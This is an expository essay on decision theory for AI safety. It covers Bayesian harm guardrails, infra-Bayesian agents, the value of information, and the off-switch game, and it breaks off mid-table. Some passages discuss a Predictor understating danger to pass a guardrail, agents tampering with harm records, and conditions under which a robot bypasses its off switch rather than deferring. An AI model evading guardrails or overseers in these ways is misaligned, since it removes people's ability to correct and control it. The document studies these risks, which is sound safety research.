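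Besides moving the satellite or ignoring the object, an operator can often collect more data. If a collision would cost 10,000 and has a probability of 0.00005, ignoring the object has an expected cost of 0.5. If better tracking costs 0.1 and would show whether the object will hit, it is the best choice, even though moving the satellite at once would be too expensive. A low probability computed from poor data can therefore be a reason to investigate.

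The Bayesian reply works well if records support the prior and the operator knows the costs. Elkantassi and Davison themselves would recommend a Bayesian approach if reliable prior information were available for each encounter. If a kind of harm has never happened, the designer has no records to check the prior against and might want some protection against a bad prior.

### A bound from the worst plausible theory

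*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a separate program that estimates how likely each of an AI agent's actions is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. The guardrail has a countable list of theories of how the world works, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem.

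| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The average probability of harm over the posterior is 0.043, so a guardrail that applied a limit of 0.05 to the average would allow the action. But if theory 2 is true, the real probability of harm is 0.3. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee that outvotes the one member with the right theory.

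Their guardrail instead uses as its bound the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps theories 1 and 2, and the bound is 0.3. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three, and the bound is 0.9.

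P(i\*) is the prior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δP(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the plausible set, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound.

The proof uses W, which is 1 divided by the current posterior probability of the true theory. The expected value of W never rises. Suppose that a coin is fair under the true theory and lands heads 90% of the time under a rival theory. Both theories start with probability 1/2, so W starts at 2. A head lowers the true theory's probability to 0.36 and raises W to 2.8. A tail raises that probability to 0.83 and lowers W to 1.2. Because the coin is in fact fair, heads and tails are equally likely, and the expected value of W after the flip is still 2.

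By Ville's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and its expected value never rises, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Applying this to the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability, with k = 1/δ, shows that the posterior has at most a chance δ of ever falling to δ times the prior. A theory that stays above this level always passes the test for the plausible set.

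This argument allows observations to depend on one another and on the agent's actions, because each step takes all earlier observations as given. If the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the posterior converges on the true theory, and eventually a different bound holds, based on the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. However, the theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes.

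The main bound is an upper probability over the set of plausible theories. The guardrail uses Bayesian weights to choose which theories belong in the set, then ignores the differences between their weights. So someone who accepts probabilities for learning can still use a set of theories to decide what is safe.

### Realizability and the cost of caution

The guarantee requires P(i\*) to be greater than 0. This assumption, called realizability, says that the true environment is among the hypotheses to which the learner gives positive prior probability. In the proof, W starts at 1/P(i\*), so Ville's inequality gives no useful limit if P(i\*) is 0. No positive α would be small enough either. (Infra-Bayesian agents are one attempt to do without this assumption.)

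Realizability means that the list of theories a system considers includes the true one. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft post, argues that checking this for an open-ended system amounts to checking that its model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem itself. This is slightly overstated, because a list can include the true theory without anyone knowing which one it is, just as a medical handbook can include a patient's disease before the diagnosis. But nobody can check that a list of theories about the whole world is complete.

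Even if the assumption is true, nobody knows P(i\*), the prior probability of the true theory, or therefore how small α has to be. If P(i\*) is 0.01 and we want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005. A more complicated true theory is likely to have a smaller prior, so α must be smaller and the guardrail has to keep a larger number of alarming theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on an agent that chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, where any reward above a certain level caused an explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories with equal priors, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0 and rarely rejected any when α was close to 1, where explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The test favours averaging, though, because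 the experimenters drew the true theory from the agent's prior. The case for the cautious bound is strongest when the prior is wrong but still gives the true theory some probability, and the experiment did not test that situation.

The limit on each action's probability of harm also needs to account for repeated actions, since small risks add up. If each action independently had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions would be 93%.

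Caution can help when records of harm might be false. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the two theories. With a small enough α, the plausible set is very likely to contain both. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

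### The pessimistic agent

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter had used the most probable world-models in a similar way, but to choose actions rather than block them. Their idealised agent ranks its models by posterior probability and adds them to a set in that order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the models in the set, a rule called maximin expected value.

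Suppose the three theories in the table predict rewards of 10, 10 and −100 for a new plan, and all predict 6 for a familiar one. The new plan has the higher posterior-weighted average, 7.8. An agent that keeps 95% of the posterior drops theory 3 and also picks the new plan. One that keeps 99% includes theory 3 and picks the familiar plan.

Unlike the guardrail, the pessimistic agent does not need a definition of harm. Cohen and Hutter proved that, if its models include the truth, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. Pessimism also discourages the agent from trying anything new, so they let it hand control to a mentor and showed that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a mentor to limit excessive caution in their guardrail. Both proposals assume realizability, and neither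 gives a practical way to compute a posterior over theories of the real world.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a system that could provide such predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this system, Scientist AI, as a model of the world made of weighted causal hypotheses, plus a program that uses them to answer questions. The paper argues that the Bayesian approach prevents overconfident predictions, and that more computing power reliably improves accuracy. However, while more computing power can bring the answers closer to the Bayesian posterior, the posterior may be wrong if the data or the prior are poor.

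*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal account, centered on the Predictor, a network trained to estimate the posterior probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset and a prior. The dataset distinguishes facts from claims. If a company's press release says that a drug is safe, the dataset records that the company said so, and the Predictor estimates the probability that the drug is safe. This distinction is meant to keep the probability of a claim from depending on the style of the question, as it can in a language model. The paper specifies what converting data into this form must achieve, but gives no algorithm for doing it.

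The design relies on coherent probabilities in at least two places. For a hard question, the system can propose several possible explanations, ask the Predictor how probable the answer is under each, and average the results. This agrees with a direct answer only if the Predictor obeys the law of total probability. A guardrail also compares the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains, and withholds the answer or action if the difference is too large. A rise in the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.02 is a difference of 0.70. If a change of wording could shift one of the two estimates by that much, a real increase in danger could disappear from the comparison. (In Potash's coherence test, the average gap between direct and implied answers was smaller than 0.70 for every model.)

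The main guarantee concerns deception. Training depends only on the dataset and the prior, and never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The Predictor could get a seriously harmful plan past the guardrail only by understating the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that networks with such a pattern are very rare and that nothing in training selects for them. From these two claims and some assumptions about how training proceeds, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The weakest of these premises is that dangerous networks are rare, because the paper only argues for it and nobody has measured it in a real system.

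The guarantee does not cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than the real frequency of harm. If the dataset contains no sign of a hazard, the posterior may give it a very low probability, and even an honest Predictor would let the action through. The guardrail in this design also uses a single probability, which for the three theories in the table would be close to the average of 0.043 rather than the cautious bound of 0.3.

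*AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection. Before an agent installs a software patch, for example, the system would compare the Predictor's estimates with preset safety limits and supplement them with partly independent controls. These controls could catch a hazard missing from the Predictor's data, provided they do not rely on the same data.

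## What can be guaranteed when the real world is outside the system's hypotheses?

The guardrail bound in the previous section assumes realizability, which means that the true environment is one of the system's hypotheses. This is almost certainly false for a system that acts in the open world. The system has to be able to compute with each of its hypotheses, and the world, which includes people, other AI systems and the system's own hardware, is far more complex than any hypothesis it could use.

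The assumption that the real world is among the system's hypotheses can fail even in a simple game. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, imagine two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. Each wants a strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class, but such a strategy may be outside it. If Alice uses a strategy outside the class, Bob's assumption about her is false.

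### A forecaster that grows more certain and no more accurate

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a forecaster that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and starts with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads on the next toss a probability of

(h + 1) / (n + 2),

a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin does have a fixed bias, the forecasts converge on it. If the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, the assumption is false but does little harm, because the forecasts settle at 1/2.

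Now suppose the tosses come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The table gives the forecast at the end of some later runs, with the standard deviation of the forecaster's distribution over the bias.

| Tosses so far | Run just ended | Forecast for heads | Standard deviation | Next run | Tosses of the next run for which the forecast favours the wrong side |
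|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 64 heads | 0.67 | 0.04 | 128 tails | 43 |
| 255 | 128 tails | 0.33 | 0.03 | 256 heads | 85 |
| 511 | 256 heads | 0.67 | 0.02 | 512 tails | 171 |
| 1,023 | 512 tails | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1,024 heads | 341 |

At the end of each run, the forecaster gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear again until the next run is over. Its certainty about the bias is a worse error. After 511 tosses, it considers a bias below 1/2 practically impossible, yet 512 tosses later its estimate is 1/3. More data narrow its distribution but don't improve its forecasts. The forecaster has applied Bayes' theorem correctly throughout, and its probabilities are coherent.

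### A predictor that chooses the question

In Gelb's other example, a predictor called Omega has two yes/no questions whose answers are independent, each "yes" with probability 1/2. Omega asks one of them, and the agent can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or decline. A correct bet gains 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and the agent's bets.

Bob is now a Bayesian with a joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that none of these depends on how he bets. Whichever question Omega asks, Bob must assign a probability of at least 1/2 to either "yes" or "no". He therefore expects to gain at least ½ × 1.1 − ½ × 1 = 0.05 from betting, so he accepts.

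But Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. His real expected payoff is

¼ × 1.1 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, although strictly it isn't one, because Bob can win a single round. Over a hundred rounds, he is practically certain to lose money.

Ingrid, the other agent in the example, has a credal set that contains every joint distribution Bob might have chosen. However she bets, under some distribution in the set Omega asks a question she gets wrong whenever there is one. The worst expected value of betting is therefore −0.475, while declining is worth 0 under every distribution. Ingrid follows the maximin rule, so she declines. If Omega is in fact choosing questions at random, she gives up 0.05 per round by declining.

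A Bayesian can escape too, by giving some probability to the hypothesis that Omega picks questions he will get wrong. If Bob gives this hypothesis credence q and otherwise thinks the choice is random, he expects to gain 0.05 − 0.525q from betting, so he declines if q is above 0.095. He can also learn from the results. Each loss multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 1.5 and each win halves them, so if q starts at 0.01, he stops betting after about twenty rounds on average.

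Gelb's claim that Bob must either lose money or accept an odd causal structure in which his bet influences the answer seems too strong. Bob can believe that his bet has no effect on the facts and still believe that Omega predicts him, because his habits of thought cause both the prediction and the bet. He only has to stop treating Omega's choice as independent of his policy (his rule for choosing in every situation).

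An experiment with a similar predictor supports this. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent like Ingrid on Newcomb's problem, where the agent takes either both boxes or only the second. The first box contains 1. The second contains 10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the second box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so there was no ignorance for a set to represent. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, which a Bayesian can also do.

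The stronger argument for Ingrid is about computation. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would have to contain a perfect model of Bob himself. However, an agent may not need an exact model to learn. A comment on Gelb's post describes a learner that must work out which of two functions it faces. One returns the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart with one query. If it submits a network of n points that are all connected to each other, the first function returns n and the second returns 1. A reply calls such cases contrived and says no practical class of hypotheses will contain an exact description of the universe. Both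 points can be true. Bob can protect himself with a rough model of Omega, but he is then relying on a hypothesis that is not exactly true, so the standard Bayesian guarantees no longer apply.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian agent. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. Each hypothesis in the theory is a set of probability distributions, or a generalisation of such a set, and the agent judges it by its worst case. The sets represent Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds to assign a single probability.

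In the simplest version, called crisp, a hypothesis gives a credal set for each policy the agent could follow. The set contains the distributions over future events that the hypothesis allows. A hypothesis can therefore be true without being complete. One true hypothesis about the coin with doubling runs is that, at every point, at least a third of the tosses so far have landed heads. An agent that believes this can safely pay 0.3 at every toss for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, without knowing the order of the tosses. After n tosses it has paid 0.3n and received at least n/3, so it makes money.

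*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an example in which the agent's actions matter. A program sets the traffic lights in a town whose residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Their total number of trips has a stable average, which the program can learn, but the split depends on the weather, the films showing and how the lights are set. Each hypothesis fixes the average total and allows any split. In the worst case, everyone takes the road with the longer wait at its lights, so the program gets its best guarantee by making the two waits equal.

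An infra-Bayesian agent can also have ordinary prior probabilities over its hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis puts the probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.4, and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.8. If the agent gives each a weight of 1/2, it averages their worst cases and values a ticket on heads at 0.4. If it has no basis for assigning weights, it combines the two ranges into one hypothesis and values the ticket at 0.2. When each hypothesis contains only one probability distribution, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four simple environments, where the infra-Bayesian and ordinary Bayesian agents made identical choices.

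### An update that keeps to the plan

Conditioning every member of a set of probability distributions can make an agent abandon its own plan. For example, suppose someone draws a marble from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. If the marble is yellow, the agent receives 1. If not, the agent learns that it isn't yellow and then bets on red or blue, receiving 1 if the bet is correct.

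Before the draw, a plan to bet on red wins if the marble is red or yellow, which has a probability of at least 1/3. A plan to bet on blue wins if it is blue or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. An agent using the maximin rule therefore prefers to bet on blue. But if it learns that the marble isn't yellow and conditions every distribution in its set on that fact, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1, while that of blue is between 0 and 2/3. The agent now prefers to bet on red. If it foresaw this change, it would pay almost 1/3 of the prize before the draw to prevent itself from choosing later.

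Infra-Bayesianism solves this by attaching a number to each distribution. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. It gives a payoff f the value

λE_μ[f] + b,

where E_μ[f] is the expected value of f under μ. The agent's lower expectation of f is the smallest such value over all the pairs in its set. A crisp hypothesis starts with λ = 1 and b = 0 everywhere, so its lower expectation is the worst expected value over a credal set.

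When the agent observes an event, it updates each pair as follows:

1. It keeps only the part of λμ that lies on outcomes consistent with the observation.
2. It works out the payoff it would have received on each excluded outcome, multiplies this by the weight that λμ gave the outcome, and adds the total to b.
3. It subtracts one constant from all the values and divides them by another, so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1.

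For the urn, it is enough to follow the two extreme members of the set.

| Member | What remains after "not yellow" | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blue marbles | red 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60 blue marbles | red 1/3, blue 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lower expectation | | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agent bets on blue, as it planned. Before step 3, the updated value of a bet under each pair is the expected payoff on the outcomes that remain plus the expected payoff on those now excluded. This equals the value of the whole plan under that pair before the draw, so the smallest value over the set and the ranking of the plans are unchanged. Step 3 changes all the values in the same way, so it doesn't affect the ranking either.

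The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choice between red and blue depends on a payment it already knows it won't receive. If the payment for a yellow marble were 0 instead of 1, the offsets would be 0 and the agent would bet on red. The updated set therefore no longer describes only the agent's uncertainty about the marble. This is the same violation of the sure-thing principle as in Ellsberg's example, and it persists after the agent updates. For an engineer the drawback is minor, since a system that made a complete plan at the start and kept to it would choose the same way. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, so the newer part of the theory is its connection with learning.

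### What a learner can guarantee

Guarantees for learning agents usually concern regret, the gap between the reward an agent could have expected if it had known the truth and the reward it gets. The standard setting is a bandit problem, in which the agent chooses one of several options, called arms, in each of T rounds and sees the outcome.

In Kosoy's version, each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set of possible outcomes. One hypothesis is true, and in each round an adversary picks any distribution that it allows for the chosen arm. The adversary can respond to everything that has happened so far. If V is the highest worst-case expected reward that any arm has under the true hypothesis, the regret is

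T × V − expected total reward.

Kosoy and Pathak prove that a fast algorithm can keep this regret below a constant times √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round then falls in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds make it about ten times smaller. No algorithm can achieve a better dependence on T, except for the logarithmic factors. The theorem has several conditions:

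- The arms and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary space, and the reward is linear in both.
- Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy, given the arm.
- The true equations belong to the class, and some outcome satisfies them for every arm.
- The solutions of the equations must not merely graze the edge of the ball of outcomes, because a small error in the equations could then greatly change which outcomes they allow.

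A simpler algorithm in the same paper, whose regret grows as T^(2/3), illustrates how such learning works. The agent keeps a region of average outcomes that its data have shown to be possible, plus a small margin for noise. Because the equations are linear, data about one arm also help to determine what is possible for others. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. If the region contains no outcome for some arm, choose that arm. Otherwise choose the arm whose worst outcome in the region is best.
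2. Play the arm for a block of rounds and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so only a few enlargements can occur. In every other full block, the average outcome was already in the region, so the agent did at least as well as the worst case it had considered. That worst case can't be much worse than V, because the region contains hardly anything that the true equations exclude.

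This learner is pessimistic about what it knows, but it tries every arm for which it has no data. Its guarantee concerns the total reward over many rounds, with a constant that grows with the range of possible rewards. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out the learner causing a disaster while it learns.

Kosoy acknowledges that this kind of regret is weaker than usual, because it compares the agent's performance with the best worst case rather than the best arm in hindsight. Suppose an agent knows only that arm 1's reward probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2's is between 0.4 and 0.8. It plays arm 2, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.4. If the true probabilities are always 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, the agent's chance of a reward is 0.3 lower each round than it would be with arm 1, but it has no regret in Kosoy's sense.

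A good reason to accept the weaker standard is that regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a task, a result cited in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025). The paper also points out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret for all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. For example, if arm 1 did always pay with a probability of at least 0.6, and the agent in the example included this among its hypotheses, the agent would eventually average at least about 0.6. An agent that reasons about the worst case can therefore still exploit favourable conditions, provided that one of its hypotheses describes them.

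### A trap behind the better arm

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for problems of this kind. In one test, which used the two arms with ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, the agent chose arm 2. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain that the true values lay at one particular corner of the permitted region, and those certain that arm 1 was better chose badly. This shows only that some priors lead to bad choices. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also choose arm 2, since its average is 0.6, against 0.5 for arm 1.

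In a more informative experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the arm that rewards more often also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gives the two arrangements of the arms equal prior probabilities, but has no prior probability for whether the world is safe or risky. It judges each arm by how it does in the worse of the two kinds of world. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the shortfall in reward from the best policy in the actual world.

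| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds are risky, and far better than one whose prior is badly wrong. It performs poorly when most worlds are safe because it is too cautious, with a median regret of 39.6, about what an agent would lose by playing the worse arm in every one of 100 rounds.

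The comparison between the Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. The reported regrets imply that in a risky world each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe, which lowers its average reward by 10. A Bayesian that gives the risky world probability q therefore expects that arm to beat the other by 0.4 − 10q per pull, which is negative once q exceeds 0.04. With a prior of 0.05, the Bayesian would start out as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, even if the true probability of a risky world were 0.99. With a prior of 0.01, the expected advantage is 0.3, so the Bayesian would take the trapped arm, and would be right to do so if only 1% of worlds are risky.

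The infra-Bayesian agent still has one advantage. If the loss from the catastrophe were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the Bayesian's threshold would fall to 0.004, and a designer would have to check whether the prior was accurate at that scale. The infra-Bayesian agent would avoid the trap without needing any such number.

### Choosing the sets

A designer who uses sets still has to decide what they contain, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of prior. In the trap experiment, the agent considered worlds with a trap behind the better-paying arm, but none with a trap behind the other. If the designers had added those worlds, then once the agent knew which arm paid more often, its worst case would have been 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 for that arm and 0.3 − 10 = −9.7 for the other. If it had to pick one arm, it would have picked the better-paying one, which is the trap in the experiment's risky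 worlds. Considering more dangers would therefore have made the agent less safe in the worlds it actually faced.

Worst-case reasoning can also leave an agent with no guidance. If a medical system's set allows that any treatment could be fatal, and that withholding treatment could be too, all its options have the same worst case. A narrower set would give them different worst cases, but the designer needs grounds for excluding possibilities, much as a Bayesian needs grounds for a prior. Sometimes the evidence supplies those grounds, as the survival records did for the two machine components.

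Kosoy and Pathak say that even with sets, the class must still contain a true hypothesis, although that hypothesis can be partial. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that describes objects with fixed probabilities and people with a set. If the set excludes something that people actually do, the guarantee no longer applies. The designer can widen the set until it allows any behaviour, but its worst case might then be a household that obstructs the robot at every step, and a guarantee for that case would be of little use. The theory removes a condition that no real system can meet, and leaves the designer to choose between hypotheses that are more likely to be true and hypotheses that give stronger guarantees. This is progress, but nobody can prove that a useful hypothesis about people's behaviour is true.

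One way to construct such hypotheses is to leave out detail. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an overview of Gelb's series of posts, describes models that group many detailed states into a few coarse ones. The agent replaces the unknown detail with a set of possible transitions between the coarse states, and its performance guarantees still hold in the detailed world. A delivery robot could treat "the corridor is blocked" as one state, whatever is blocking it, and allow any probability between 0.5 and 0.9 that the corridor will be clear a minute later.

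Computation is a more immediate obstacle. For tasks with several steps, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret can stay within a constant times H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in each attempt, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of attempts. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve similar regret. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm is efficient, meaning that its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. However, they show that several small generalisations of their setting are NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for them and most computer scientists believe none exists. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and single-step decisions, and their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the bounds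 don't guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks.

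## Would an agent with imprecise beliefs seek information and defer to people?

The learning agents in the previous section improve by gathering data. A Bayesian agent never expects free data to leave it worse off, but an agent with a credal set sometimes does, and it may even give up some reward to avoid seeing the data. This matters for safety because a person's approval or veto is also information, and designers want a system to seek it.

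### Why free information helps a Bayesian

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected value for an agent that maximises it and updates by conditioning. Information is free if looking at it changes neither the options nor their payoffs. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds 8 black marbles and 2 white, and urn Y holds 2 black and 8 white. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble comes from, and a bet gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

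An agent that bets without further information expects to gain 1. If it first learns which urn the marble comes from, it will bet if the urn is X, where the bet is worth 2.2, and decline if the urn is Y, where the bet is worth −0.2. An agent that learns first therefore expects to gain ½ × 2.2 + ½ × 0 = 1.1.

For the general proof, let p_k be the probability of seeing evidence k, and let v_jk be the expected value of option j given that evidence. Choosing now is worth

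max over j of Σ p_k v_jk,

while looking first is worth

Σ p_k (max over j of v_jk).

The option that is best now will still be available after the agent looks. So for each k, the best option at that point is worth at least as much as that one, and the second sum can't be smaller than the first. It is larger if the agent might see something that makes another option better.

Good's argument assumes that the agent is certain it will condition correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a precise agent without this certainty may be rationally required to refuse free information. Suppose the agent in the urn example might misread the evidence, betting on urn Y and declining on urn X. Misreading would be worth −0.1, so the agent does better by not looking if the chance of misreading exceeds 1 in 12. Neth's point applies to the language models that updated inaccurately in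 Filbry and colleagues' tests, whatever form their uncertainty takes.

### Evidence that widens the range

A credal set causes a different problem. Let H be "a fair coin landed heads", and let E be an independent event whose probability e could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent will learn whether H and E agree, meaning both are true or both are false. For example, if E is "the witness reports the coin correctly", the witness says "heads" exactly when H and E agree.

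The probability of agreement is ½e + ½(1 − e) = ½, whatever e is. The probability of H is therefore ½e/½ = e after a report of "heads" and 1 − e after a report of "tails". Since e could be anything, either report widens the agent's probability for H from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, an effect called dilation.

The philosopher Roger White objected that if the agent knows its range will be 0 to 1 whatever it hears, it should already have that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the reports "heads" and "tails" lead to different credal sets, even though both sets give the same interval for H. A member with e = 0.9 gives H a probability of 0.9 after "heads" and 0.1 after "tails", which average to 1/2. So each member's present credence equals the credence it expects to have later. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but dilation can still leave the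 agent worse off.

Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Buying it before the report is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 under every distribution in the set. After either report, its worst expected value is −0.4, so an agent that follows the maximin rule will decline it and get 0. If the agent foresees this, it will pay almost 0.1 to buy the ticket without hearing the witness. (If e were known to lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the agent would buy the ticket after either report and would have no reason to avoid the witness.)

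The report is not harmful in itself under any member of the set. If the later choice were based on one member alone, hearing the report would, by Good's theorem, have an expected value of at least 0.1 under that member, and 0.3 under the member with e = 1. Bradley and Steele compare the set to a committee whose members would each welcome the evidence if they were in charge, but who know that the committee's rule will determine the later choice.

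### Avoiding the cost

The simplest remedy is to fix a plan in advance. Planning to listen and then buy the ticket whatever the witness says is worth 0.1 under every distribution, the same as buying it at once. More generally, an agent that looks can still plan to ignore what it sees, so its best plan with free information has a worst case at least as good as its best plan without it. The infra-Bayesian update makes an agent keep to such a plan. The drawback is that after the report, the agent buys a ticket it would decline if it decided using its conditioned credal set.

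Switching to maximality as the decision rule also helps, because it permits the agent to listen, although it also permits the agent to pay a small amount not to. Under maximality, the agent may either buy or decline after either report, so it can't predict its own choice. For the member with e = 1, listening could be worth 0.3 if the agent later buys only after "heads", or −0.2 if it buys only after "tails". Buying now is worth 0.1, so it is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than listening.

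Bradley and Steele prove that an agent using their version of this rule is always permitted to take free information. For any member of the credal set, the possible values of taking the information include the value of then maximizing expected utility by that member's updated probabilities. By Good's theorem, that value is at least as high as the value of choosing now. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for credal sets does better. On their account, rules that keep complete preferences but drop independence can require an agent to sacrifice something to avoid information, while rules that drop completeness only permit this. Permission is enough for an engineer, who can add an instruction to take free information whenever the rule allows it.

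The last option is to accept that ignorance can be useful. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld described such cases in 2008, and *When Ignorance is Bliss*, by Grünwald and Halpern, argues that an agent with a credal set is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, because this avoids dilation. That is a good reason to ignore a witness of unknown reliability, but a weak reason to pay to silence the witness, since the agent could ignore the report for free. Planning ahead therefore seems the best remedy for a system whose designers control how it makes decisions.

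### The off-switch game

A person who can stop a machine also provides it with information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to maximise value for a person but doesn't know the value, U, of an action it is considering. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
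- It can defer by proposing the action and waiting, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

An overseer who makes no mistakes allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. If U is 10, deferring and acting are both worth 10. If U is −10, deferring is worth 0 and acting −10. Deferring is therefore at least as good as either alternative in every state.

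Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a robot with a single probability distribution, and show that deferring is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative. Because the comparison holds in every state, it also holds under every distribution in a credal set. But a maximin robot may lose the strict advantage. If its set includes a distribution under which the action is certain to be harmful, deferring and switching itself off both have a worst-case expected value of 0.

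Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to Good's theorem, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive. If the person pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing and have no reason to wait. The result holds despite dilation because the person makes the final choice. If the robot only asked for an opinion and then decided for itself, a person of unknown reliability would be like the witness to the coin toss, and a maximin robot might prefer not to ask.

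### An overseer who makes mistakes

Now suppose the action gains 10 with probability p and loses 10 otherwise, and the overseer makes the wrong decision at a rate of ε in both cases. Acting is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1),

and deferring is worth

10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε).

If ε is below 1/2, a precise agent acts when p is above 1 − ε, switches itself off when p is below ε, and defers in between. The table compares this agent with maximin agents and shows the worst expected values for the maximin agents. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any real system.

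| Agent | p | ε | Act | Defer | Switch off | Choice |
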